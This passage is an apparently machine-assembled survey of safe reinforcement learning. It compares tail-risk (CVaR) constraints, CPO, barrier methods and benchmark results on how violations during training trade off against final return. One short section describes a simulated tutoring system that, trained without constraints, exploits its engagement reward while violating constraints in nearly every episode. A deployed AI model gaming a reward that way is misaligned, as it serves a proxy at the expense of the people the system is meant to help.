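To pass at α = 0.1, the robot could cut its mean cost to about 7.5 with the same spread, or its standard deviation to about 2.8 with the same mean. The second option might sacrifice less reward, but it requires the robot to behave much more consistently. Even a robot that just passes sometimes exceeds the limit of 25. With a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 10, it would do so in about 4 per cent of episodes.

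A designer could instead lower the limit on the average, but Yang objects that it is hard to tell how far. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can't average more than ten times the overall mean, so a limit of 2.5 on the mean guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 for any distribution. That limit may be far stricter than necessary, since the robot in the table would meet the CVaR limit with a mean three times as high.

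### Two versions of WCSAC

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) (Yang et al., 2021) replaces the mean cost with an estimate of the CVaR, both in the policy's objective and in the update of the weight on cost. For the robot in the table, SAC-Lag lowers this weight because the mean cost is 5 below the limit. WCSAC raises it because the CVaR is above the limit, by 3 at α = 0.5 and by 12.5 at α = 0.1. At α = 1, the 2021 version of WCSAC is identical to SAC-Lag.

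That version assumes that future costs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. One neural network estimates their mean and another their variance, again from the observed cost and the estimates for the next step. The algorithm then puts the estimated mean and variance into the formula above.

The formula can be badly wrong when costs are not normally distributed. The earlier robot, with a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and no cost in the others, has a standard deviation of 60, so the formula gives a CVaR of 125 at α = 0.1 instead of 200. Both figures are over the limit of 25, so the weight still rises. But if the bad episode has a cost of 38, the formula gives 24 and the robot passes, although the worst tenth of its episodes averages 38. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. For a robot whose cost is 0 or 20 with equal probability, it gives 27.5, which is higher than the cost of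 any episode.

The second version, from 2023, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Its cost critic is an implicit quantile network, which takes a state, an action and a fraction τ, and estimates the level that the future cost stays below with probability τ. During training, the penalty for estimating too low is τ/(1 − τ) times the penalty for estimating too high by the same amount. For τ = 0.9 the ratio is nine to one, so the estimate settles at roughly the level that one outcome in ten exceeds. To estimate the CVaR, the algorithm averages the network's estimates at random fractions between 1 − α and 1. Each training update takes about twice as long as in the Gaussian version.

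### What Yang's experiments found

Yang first tested the Gaussian version on a simulated robot that starts from a random position and must reach a fixed goal near one fixed hazard. The limit was 15. Each algorithm had three training runs of 3 million steps, followed by 300 test episodes in total.

| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Worst half | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
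| SAC-Lag | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lag met its limit on average, but nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Their cost was two and a half times that of the worst tenth under SAC, which had no limit. Each version of WCSAC met the limit at its own risk level, but only the most cautious one kept the cost of the worst tenth below 15. That version also had the lowest return of the five, although the loss is small compared with the −20.1 return of a robot acting at random. WCSAC with α = 0.9 had a higher return and a lower cost than SAC-Lag, but with three runs each, this difference may be due to chance.

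A simple game then tested the two versions of WCSAC on different cost distributions. A spy goes on up to 100 missions and chooses how much risk to take on each. Riskier missions bring more information, which is the reward, and leave more traces, which are the cost. The total of 100 small costs is close to normally distributed, and at α = 0.1 both versions kept it within the limit. In a second game, spies who have learned too little after five missions must retire, so total costs cluster around two values. The Gaussian version then met the limit only for α between 0.7 and 1, and exceeded it by more as α fell. The quantile version met the limit at every risk level tested.

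The hardest tests used Safety Gym with a limit of 25, ten training runs of 4.5 million steps and 1,000 test episodes per algorithm. In PointGoal, a small robot drives to a goal past several hazards and a vase. In CarButton, a car must press the correct button while avoiding hazards and moving objects.

| Algorithm | PointGoal: return | Average cost | Worst half | CarButton: return | Average cost | Worst half |
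|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| SAC-Lag | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile WCSAC, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Quantile WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile versions met their limits in both tasks. In PointGoal, the return was 40 per cent lower when they limited the worst half of episodes instead of the average. In CarButton, the safe policies hardly did the task. A quantile critic is not always needed to keep the average within the limit, since PPO-Lagrangian did so in PointGoal with a higher return of 17.8.

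In both tasks, SAC-Lag and Gaussian WCSAC quickly settled on a low weight for cost while the true cost was still far over the limit. Yang infers that the critics' estimates wrongly showed the policies to be safe. Gaussian WCSAC's assumption that costs are normally distributed can't fully explain this, because SAC-Lag uses only the mean and failed in the same way. Yang suspects that quantile critics lead to better exploration and less overfitting, but did not test this.

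The evidence is weaker for safety during training than for final policies. In the first experiment, and in a similar one with random layouts, versions with a smaller α committed fewer violations while learning. But early in training the SAC-Lag robot sometimes drove into the hazard and got stuck there, and Yang reports similar behaviour from the other methods. Yang lists the lack of a safe training process as a limitation of WCSAC, and a later part of the same dissertation uses a guide policy trained in advance.

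### A bad episode has to happen first

Suppose again that one episode in ten costs 200 and the others cost nothing. The chance that the first ten episodes all cost nothing is 35 per cent. In that case the mean, the variance and every quantile of the observed costs are 0, so these observations would not make WCSAC more cautious than SAC-Lag.

The two algorithms behave differently after a bad episode. If one of the first ten episodes is bad, the mean is 20, so SAC-Lag would not raise its weight. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 200, so WCSAC would raise its weight sharply if its critic had learned that value correctly. Limiting the tail can therefore prevent repeated bad episodes that a limit on the average would permit.

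A policy can meet limits on both the average cost and the CVaR and still cause very rare disasters. If one episode in 1,000 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is only 10, because it averages the disaster with 99 harmless episodes. At α = 0.01 the CVaR is 100, and the robot exceeds the limit. But a smaller α leaves fewer relevant episodes to learn from, and the robot has a 37 per cent chance of not seeing the disaster at all in 1,000 episodes.

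*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that the error in an estimated CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error in the critic's quantiles. The bound is about 3δ for α = 0.1 and 10δ for α = 0.01. It guarantees little early in training, when δ may be large.

Keswani and colleagues also criticise how WCSAC sets its weight. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the weight stays too low and the violations continue. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, still uses a quantile critic to choose actions, but it adjusts the weight based on the worst share of recent episodes. The critic's underestimates therefore no longer keep the weight low, but the weight still rises only after bad episodes have happened.

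Keswani and colleagues tested four values of the risk level α between 0.2 and 1 and found that smaller values lowered the average cost during training while returns stayed competitive. With α = 1, the cost was often near or above the limit. This is evidence that a tail limit reduces harm in training, but not that training is safe from the start.

SL-SAC's final policies had the lowest average cost in seven of ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, including one tie with WCSAC. In the two tasks where a robot has to reach goals among hazards, WCSAC's cost was lower than SL-SAC's, but its return was about half as high. These are average costs, so they don't show how well either algorithm controlled its worst episodes.

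### Caution where data are thin

An agent could instead try to recognise which of its cost estimates rest on too little data. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five cost critics with different starting weights, and each critic randomly skips about a fifth of the training samples. Their estimates tend to differ more where data are sparse. BCPPO adds a penalty proportional to how much they differ, which steers the policy away from actions whose cost is poorly known.

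To test whether disagreement between critics reflects missing data, Hou and colleagues removed the data from one region of the environment and retrained the critics. Disagreement then identified that region better than it did when they removed the same amount of data elsewhere. But critics can also agree on a wrong answer, so agreement doesn't prove safety.

The penalty is also scaled by the same Lagrange multiplier as the ordinary cost, so it has no effect while the multiplier is zero. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the multiplier was above zero in only 0.1 per cent of the recorded updates. At the start of training, an agent that has not yet exceeded its average limit may therefore receive no penalty for unfamiliar actions.

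Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other algorithms in 175 training runs across five tasks. No competitor had both a higher average return and a lower tail cost than BCPPO in any task. Eighteen of the final policies met the cost limit on average but exceeded it in the tail. But the tail figure for each policy is only the worst of 20 test episodes. The cost was also artificial, combining a small penalty for forceful actions with an occasional spike, so the experiment tests how algorithms handle rare costs more than how they avoid physical hazards.

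*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of the cost-return and uses two thresholds to give the robot a learning signal before it collides. This requires the designer to know in advance which situations come before a collision. The formal verification takes place after training, so it can't certify the policies the robot uses during training.

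### When caution stops the agent from learning

A tail limit can also make an agent too cautious to find a good policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route usually costs 2, but in some episodes a hidden guard raises the cost to 20. The limit is 5 and α is 0.05.

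If the guard is present in 15 per cent of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but 20 in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. An agent with a limit on the average should therefore take the short route, and an agent with a limit on the tail should take the long one. SAC-Lag took the short route in all ten training runs. WCSAC found the long route in only six of ten, and in three when the guard was present in 10 per cent of episodes.

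In the failed runs, WCSAC stayed safe but took neither route and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to its critic overestimating the cost of the long route. The agent avoided that route, despite a small bonus placed along the way to encourage exploration, and so never collected the data that would have corrected the estimate.

The ORAC algorithm keeps WCSAC's cautious policy but explores with a more optimistic one. It trains several critics and shifts each action towards those that might have a higher reward or a lower tail cost than the average estimate. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. It also needed fewer steps on average (230,000 against 308,000 with the more frequent guard), counting each failed run as 500,000 steps.

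Optimistic exploration is not necessarily more harmful, since ORAC had a lower cost than WCSAC early in training in one Safety-Gymnasium task. But ORAC may try an unsafe action because that action's cost might be low, and McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration.

The loss of return from limiting the worst episodes varied greatly between the larger tasks. In PointGoal1, with a limit of 10 and α = 0.5, WCSAC's return was only 4 per cent below SAC-Lag's, while the average cost of its worst half of episodes was 8.7, compared with 25.4 for SAC-Lag. In a simulated building with occasional power cuts, the agent had to keep the temperature comfortable while using little electricity from the grid. Limiting the worst 5 per cent of episodes there lowered the return from −606 under SAC-Lag to −1,418 under WCSAC and −1,299 under ORAC.

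### When safe episodes earn too little

More exploration does not help if the task offers few episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Tetteh and Fleming tested this in October 2026, in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, with a cost limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes. They first tested five algorithms that limit only the average cost. Across three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

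They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs. One used a quantile critic much like WCSAC's, and another gave the robot its remaining cost budget as an input. None of the policies they tested in PointGoal1 met the limit. As the constraints tightened, returns fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130.

The results were much better in locomotion tasks, where a simulated runner must not exceed a speed limit. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC, met the tail limit in every run on three of four tasks. With the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, it had a return of 2,868 and no cost in any test episode.

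It did not need a tail estimate to do this, because a version that penalised only the average cost was just as safe, with a return of 2,948 after twice as much training. SAC-Lag also met the tail limit in a single run when Tetteh and Fleming lowered its average-cost limit from 25 to 10, though its return was only 1,693. In these tasks, a stricter limit on the average was enough to control the worst episodes.

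Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference comes from how often an agent can be both safe and successful. OQ-SAC was safe in all of its HalfCheetah episodes and still earned a high return. In PointButton1, where a robot has to find and press buttons, only 7 per cent of its episodes were safe, though some of those also had high returns. A runner can respect a speed limit by slowing down, but a robot looking for a goal may have to pass close to hazards.

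They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one training run for each setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The robot with two hazards earned no reward and stayed within the limit in 94 per cent of episodes, but its cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 116. A robot that does little and usually stays within the limit can therefore still be unsafe. A single run per setting is not enough to show how the number of hazards affects the worst episodes.

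The tail may still be controllable in navigation, despite these failures. Tetteh and Fleming trained for only 1 million steps, whereas Yang used 4.5 million in PointGoal and McCarthy and colleagues used 5 million in PointGoal1. Both of the longer runs kept the worst half of episodes within the limit, but neither study tested the worst tenth in those tasks, which is a much harder target. McCarthy and colleagues also used shorter episodes, of 400 steps. A longer run might control the worst tenth too, but it would also give the robot more time to do harm while it learns.

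## How do violations and final return trade off in experiments?

Within a single algorithm, a stricter safety setting usually reduces violations and slows learning. The pattern is much weaker between algorithms, because some violate the limit less often than others and still end with a better policy. Many of the highest returns also come from final policies that are unsafe, so they aren't evidence that violations during training lead to a better safe policy.

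### Three more methods and their guarantees

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts how far the policy can move in one update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use episodes from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. CPO makes the change with the largest estimated gain in reward, provided that the estimated cost stays within the limit b and the new policy differs from the old one by at most a step size δ. The new policy's expected discounted cost is then at most

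b + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. The guarantee assumes that CPO solves this problem exactly and that some permitted change exists, which is certain only if the current policy is feasible. Otherwise CPO makes a recovery update that only reduces cost. The second term can be larger than the limit itself, as an earlier example showed, and making it ten times smaller requires a δ 100 times smaller, which slows learning.

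Log-barrier methods add η log(b − expected cost) to the expected return, where b is the cost limit and η is a small weight. This term falls towards minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit. Its push away from the limit is η divided by the remaining margin, so it is ten times stronger at a margin of 1 than at a margin of 10. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) combines the barrier with update steps that shrink near the limit. The resulting method, LB-SGD, keeps every policy feasible with high probability if the first policy is safe, the objectives are smooth, and the agent follows the prescribed rules for step sizes and sampling. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that the number of samples needed for an accurate update grows with the inverse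 fourth power of the margin, so a margin ten times smaller needs 10,000 times as many. SAC-LB, a version of SAC, replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a smoothed barrier that stays finite beyond the limit. It can therefore start from an unsafe policy, but it lacks LB-SGD's safety guarantee.

Conservative safety critics need only a signal that indicates whether the agent has failed, for example by falling over. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to overestimate the probability of failure after each action. Before acting, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy until it finds one that the critic rates as safe enough. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. With high probability, the chance of failure after each update is at most the accepted level plus a sampling error and a term like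 the one in CPO's bound, minus an amount that grows with the critic's overestimate. This assumes that the critic does overestimate the risk, which it can't do reliably until it has seen failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that an agent learning only from a failure signal must fail a few times.

The original tests of CPO show why its approach can help during training. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay within a narrower area. With an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, the robot roughly kept to the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Its constraint cost then rose sharply because the multiplier had not had time to grow. CPO recalculates the multiplier from scratch at each update and held the cost close to the limit. In simpler tasks, starting the ordinary multiplier at 1,000 kept the robot safe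 but greatly reduced its return.

### Five algorithms on the same tasks

Eckel and colleagues measured performance during training and the performance of the final policies for CPO, SAC-Lag, SAC-LB, WCSAC (α = 0.5) and TRPO-Lag (the TRPO-Lagrangian algorithm from Safety Gym). They trained each algorithm three times on every task, with different random seeds.

The first set of tasks, Circle2D, is designed to keep runs short and easy to inspect. An agent starts to the right of a circular cost region and gets more reward the closer it is to a point inside. To get as close as possible without entering the region, it has to go round to a corridor on the left. Circle2D has four levels. At level 0, the agent can't enter the cost region but incurs a cost of 1 each time it tries. At the other levels it can enter, and levels 2 and 3 add dead ends that give some reward. Episodes last 50 steps, the cost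 limit is 5, and each run lasts a million steps.

SAC-Lag and SAC-LB sometimes reached the left corridor at level 0, but only SAC-LB reached it within the limit at level 1, and no algorithm did so at levels 2 and 3. TRPO-Lag exceeded the limit at levels 1 to 3 by driving straight through the region, with a cost of about 9. WCSAC usually settled quickly in a nearby spot with a low cost and a modest return. At level 3, for example, its cost was 0.01 and its return was −15.4, compared with a return of −4.4 for TRPO-Lag's unsafe route.

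Level 2 was an exception for WCSAC. None of its runs found the safe route to the corridor. Some ignored the cost region, and others settled in a dead end where they incurred no cost. Averaged together, these runs had a return of −11.6 and a cost of 3.5, which misleadingly resembles a fairly successful policy within the limit.

The other three tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointCircle1, a small robot earns reward for circling quickly but must stay between two boundaries. In PointGoal1, it drives to goals among hazards, and in HopperVelocity, a one-legged robot must hop forward without exceeding a speed limit. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the average return and cost of the final policies.

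| Algorithm | PointCircle1: return | Cost | PointGoal1: return | Cost | HopperVelocity: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 19.8 | 75 | −1.6 | 27 | 868 | 15 |
| CPO | 35.5 | 13 | −0.4 | 43 | 531 | 19 |
| SAC-Lag | 57.5 | 182 | 25.7 | 57 | 1,218 | 265 |
| SAC-LB | 44.5 | 120 | 26.4 | 65 | 1,175 | 369 |
| WCSAC | 1.3 | 93 | −5.1 | 42 | 458 | 75 |

In PointCircle1, only CPO met the cost limit. SAC-Lag's return was 62 per cent higher than CPO's, but its cost was more than seven times the limit. Higher cost did not always come with higher return. TRPO-Lag and WCSAC both had much higher costs than CPO and lower returns. WCSAC, which had been very conservative in Circle2D, ended with almost no return and a cost nearly four times the limit.

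No algorithm met the limit in PointGoal1. Oddly, CPO's cost there averaged only about 10 per episode during training but 43 in the final test. The worst half of its test episodes averaged 85, so the other half had little or no cost. Eckel and colleagues tested each final policy for only ten episodes, so a few bad episodes could account for the difference.

In HopperVelocity, TRPO-Lag achieved 71 per cent of SAC-Lag's return with 6 per cent of its cost. SAC-Lag earned its extra return with a policy that broke the speed limit, so a designer who needs a policy within the limit would choose TRPO-Lag.

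### When cost rate and EMCC disagree

The cost rate counts unsafe steps over the whole of training, while EMCC measures how long they continue without a break. Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC separately for each third of training and averaged only the worst tenth of the values. For PointCircle1, they found:

| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
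|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 83% | 77% | 58% |
| CPO | 0.05 | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 71% | 26% | 21% |
| SAC-LB | 0.24 | 70% | 27% | 48% |
| WCSAC | 0.18 | 84% | 56% | 64% |

SAC-Lag had the worst cost rate, with a third of its steps unsafe, but the best EMCC in the last two thirds of training. It crossed the boundaries often but did not stay outside for long. WCSAC had about half as many unsafe steps, but they came in much longer consecutive stretches.

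At level 3 of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 20 per cent and WCSAC's was 50 per cent. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, although its final policy had a cost of 8.3 and WCSAC's had almost none.

A low EMCC doesn't prove that a method is safe. At levels 1 to 3 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag had the highest cost rate and the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training. It had stopped exploring and was taking the shortest route through the cost region, so each run of unsafe steps was brief. A steady EMCC together with a steady cost above the limit is a sign of this behaviour.

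The way Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC also favours the three algorithms based on SAC. They take the longest unsafe run in each batch of episodes, and a batch contains one episode for these algorithms but 10 or 20 for CPO and TRPO-Lag. The longest run in 20 episodes is usually longer than the longest run in one, even if the robots behave identically. Part of SAC-Lag's advantage over TRPO-Lag in the table may therefore come from the calculation.

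This bias can't explain how EMCC changed during a single algorithm's training. In HopperVelocity, SAC-Lag's EMCC rose from 61 per cent in the first third of training to 97 per cent in the last, when the robot was speeding almost constantly in its worst episodes. CPO's EMCC fell from 79 to 18 per cent over the same period. More training can therefore make an agent more dangerous if the algorithm fails to enforce the limit.

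### Changing the strictness of one algorithm

Algorithms differ in many ways besides caution, so a clearer test is to vary only how strictly one algorithm avoids violations. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* with SMBPO, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate ten steps ahead. In the model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step.

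They first calculate how large C has to be. Suppose the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, and an agent that has passed the point of no return crashes within H steps. A reckless action can then earn at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on, while a safe action earns at least r_min for ever. The safe action is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if crashes follow within 10 steps and 1.73 if they can take 100 steps. A later crash needs a larger penalty because the agent discounts the penalty more heavily and can collect more reward before the crash.

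This calculation assumes that the agent can predict the results of its actions. Early in training its model is wrong in many places, so Thomas and colleagues tested how different penalties worked in practice. With a larger penalty C, the agent committed substantially fewer violations but took longer to learn to earn reward. It avoided more of the actions that its model linked to a crash, so it learned less about them. These results do not establish that a larger penalty always makes the final policy worse.

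In tests with simulated robots that had to run without falling, SMBPO also matched or exceeded the return of four other safe learning algorithms, with a fraction of their violations. But the method requires some prior knowledge. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer specifies which states are unsafe, which lets the agent recognise a predicted crash as bad.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the accepted probability of failure. A lower threshold reduced failures in every environment and slowed the growth of reward. Even with a threshold of zero, the agents failed quite often at first because the critic's early estimates were poor. The average failure rate fell below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes.

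### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

Safety-Gymnasium succeeded Safety Gym in 2023, with more robots, tasks and algorithms. Agents incur costs for touching hazards, moving objects that should stay in place, leaving a safe area or breaking a speed limit. The OmniSafe software library implements many algorithms that can be run on these tasks.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots episode return and cost throughout training for five runs of 10 million steps on each of four tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned the highest returns but had large swings in cost. P3O, which raises a penalty while the agent exceeds the cost limit, earned slightly less than PPO-Lagrangian and crossed the limit less often. However, the plots exclude data points beyond three standard deviations, so they may omit the worst episodes.

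The largest recent comparison, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite for P3O. It introduces a faster simulator and tests seven safe learning algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps for each combination. For four algorithms at the easiest level, it also measures how far cost exceeded the limit on average during training, without letting safe periods cancel unsafe ones.

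P3O learned fastest on average, scoring 0.59 on a measure of how early an algorithm achieves a high return, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPOPID, which adjusts its multiplier more smoothly. But P3O also had the largest violations in nearly every task. In Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot must keep to a speed limit, the permitted cost was 25 per episode, and P3O exceeded it by an average of more than 25 during training.

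The final policies show that these violations did not reliably pay off:

| Algorithm | Humanoid Velocity: return | Cost | Point Push: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | 47.7 | 26.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 19.9 |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | 64.3 | 24.4 |

In Humanoid Velocity, P3O violated the limit most and ended with a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS was the only one of the four algorithms that never exceeded the limit in training, but it hardly learned to run. Like CPO, it restricts the size of policy updates. In Point Push, where a robot pushes a block past hazards, FOCOPS had the best return and P3O's cost was slightly over the limit. In Spider Lift, a walking task, violations may have helped P3O, whose final return of 16.6 was slightly above PPO-Lagrangian's 15.5 when both met the limit.

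P3O's settings may explain why it violated the limit so much in these tests. Tomilin and colleagues started its penalty weight at 0.01 and raised it in steps of 10 per cent, so it took 49 increases to reach 1. OmniSafe may have used different settings, and the tasks also differ. P3O can therefore produce cautious policies in some experiments and reckless ones in others.

How quickly an algorithm corrects its multiplier affects safety during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares three ways of adjusting the multiplier in PPO. The first is the ordinary update, which adds up the excess over time. The second, PID, also responds directly to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. The third, ADRC, also comes from control engineering.

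| Method | CarButton: violation rate | Average cost | CarCircle: violation rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 84.1 | 46.7% | 33.5 |
| PID | 85.1% | 69.0 | 52.8% | 31.2 |
| ADRC | 50.2% | 34.2 | 21.4% | 18.9 |

These figures describe training rather than the final policy. ADRC reduced the average cost by 59 per cent in CarButton and 44 per cent in CarCircle. In a separate task, where a racing car drives to a goal, it kept the cost below the limit and its return was competitive or better. So a better update rule can remove some violations without an obvious loss of reward. But even ADRC had a violation rate of about half in CarButton, so its exploration was far from safe.

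The experiments with the fewest violations give the agent extra information about safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests a filter that replaces actions it predicts to be unsafe. In two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a valid filter prevented every violation during training, and the agent's return matched or exceeded those of CPO and SAC. A filter with prediction errors only reduced the number of violations. The filter's information about which actions are safe removes most of the conflict between safety and learning, but an agent with no prior knowledge doesn't have such a filter.

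### Reward that only an unsafe policy can earn

A lower return after safe training may reflect the constraint itself. *MC-CPO* (2026) gives an example from a simulated tutoring system that earns reward for keeping students engaged. When trained without constraints, the system learned to exploit this reward, reaching a return of 0.999 but violating the constraints in nearly every episode. The constrained version had almost no violations after an initial period and reached a return of 0.600, which is the theoretical return of the safe policy in this environment. Learning safely therefore did not lower its return, because the other 0.399 was available only by violating the constraints.

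The same experiment included a system that learned without constraints and blocked unsafe actions only during testing. Its training violations were identical to those of the unconstrained system.

In robot experiments too, a method can perform better while violating the constraints. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ordinary SAC performed better than the constrained method in tasks with a flying robot and an air-hockey robot, but its final policies still violated the constraints. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports that TRPO-Lag had the most violations in a hopping task and earned more reward because it did not obey the constraints.

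To test whether violations in training improve the final policy, researchers should compare only final policies that meet the same limit. In PointCircle1, only CPO's final policy meets the limit, so the experiment can't test this. In Humanoid Velocity, the final policies of all four algorithms in the table meet it, and the algorithm with the most violations in training ranks third.

### How strong is the evidence?

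Most of these comparisons use too few training runs to rank similar algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues trained their algorithms 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks and calculated how uncertain the results would have been with fewer runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval was the mean plus or minus about 90 per cent with two runs, 40 per cent with three, and 22 per cent with five. In two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, which produced a narrow interval that later runs contradicted.

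Eckel and colleagues used three runs, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues used four. Even with so few runs, the difference between final costs of 13 and 182 in PointCircle1 is probably too large to be chance, but a difference between EMCC values of 26 and 27 per cent is too small to interpret.

Settings unrelated to safety can also change how algorithms rank. In Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 25 to 81 when Tomilin and colleagues limited each update to a smaller change in the policy, while its cost stayed at about 25. FOCOPS would have seemed much better under the original setting, but PPO-Lagrangian was ahead under the new one. A lower return that seems to result from the safety constraint may therefore come from poor tuning.

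Results for the same algorithm can vary between studies. WCSAC had a return of −5.1 and a cost of 42 in Eckel and colleagues' version of PointGoal1. McCarthy and colleagues, who used shorter episodes and different settings, found that it met a stricter limit on PointGoal1 with nearly the same return as SAC-Lag. SAC-Lag met none of the three Safety-Gymnasium limits in Eckel and colleagues' experiments, but it met the limit in all four of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, where it was trained for 50 times as many steps.

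Tuning also causes violations, which the reported totals usually leave out. For PPO-Lagrangian in Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues tried at least 11 combinations of general settings, with three runs of 300 million steps for each. These runs took about 5 million episodes, twice as many as the ten runs of the main comparison. In a simulator this uses only computing time, but a designer who tuned a real robot the same way would cause most of the harm before the official experiment began.

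Violations in simulation are also unusually easy to learn from, because the robot can drive through a hazard undamaged and collect more data on the way. A simulated robot can practise for longer than most real ones. One run of 500 million steps with the small Point robot represents 46 days of continuous driving.

The benchmarks also allow some cost by design. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium is built around limits on expected total cost. An algorithm that scores well may have learned to use the permitted cost efficiently without being able to avoid harm altogether.

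Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this for Lagrangian methods. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two of them on a heating system that must keep a building within a comfortable temperature range. Some episodes start outside that range, so no policy can meet a limit of zero. The weight on violations rose to its maximum of 100 in all ten runs, and the final policies still left the range. A positive limit would have let the weight settle, but it would also have allowed the building to be too cold or too hot part of the time.

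## Can an agent reach the best policy by widening a known safe region?

An agent can explore without violations if it knows one safe policy and a limit on how fast safety can change as the policy changes. It tries policies close to the one it knows, measures how safe they are, and uses the results to certify others as safe. But it may never find the best policy, because it can only reach policies connected to its starting point by a chain of safe ones.

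### Widening the region on a line

Suppose a drone has one adjustable setting, which controls how hard it corrects when it drifts off course. Each setting has a safety margin, the smallest distance in metres that the drone keeps from a wall during a flight, and a negative margin means a collision. The designer knows that a setting of 1.0 is safe and that the margin changes by at most 2 metres per unit of the setting, a bound called a Lipschitz constant (L).

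The drone flies at 1.0 and measures a margin of 0.6. The setting would have to change by at least 0.6/2 = 0.3 to use up this margin, so every setting from 0.7 to 1.3 is safe. In general, if the margin at a setting is m, every setting within m/L of it is safe.

The drone can now fly at 1.3. Suppose the true margin falls by 1 for each unit above 1.0, so it reaches zero at 1.6. The drone measures a margin of 0.3 at 1.3, which certifies settings up to 1.45. A flight at 1.45 then certifies settings up to 1.525. Each flight halves the remaining distance to the edge at 1.6, and the drone never crosses it.

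The designer's assumed rate matters a great deal. The table shows how far the drone gets if it can only change its setting in steps of 0.1:

| Assumed rate | Highest setting certified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | The drone may fly into the wall |
| 1 (the true rate) | 1.6 | It finds every safe setting up to the edge |
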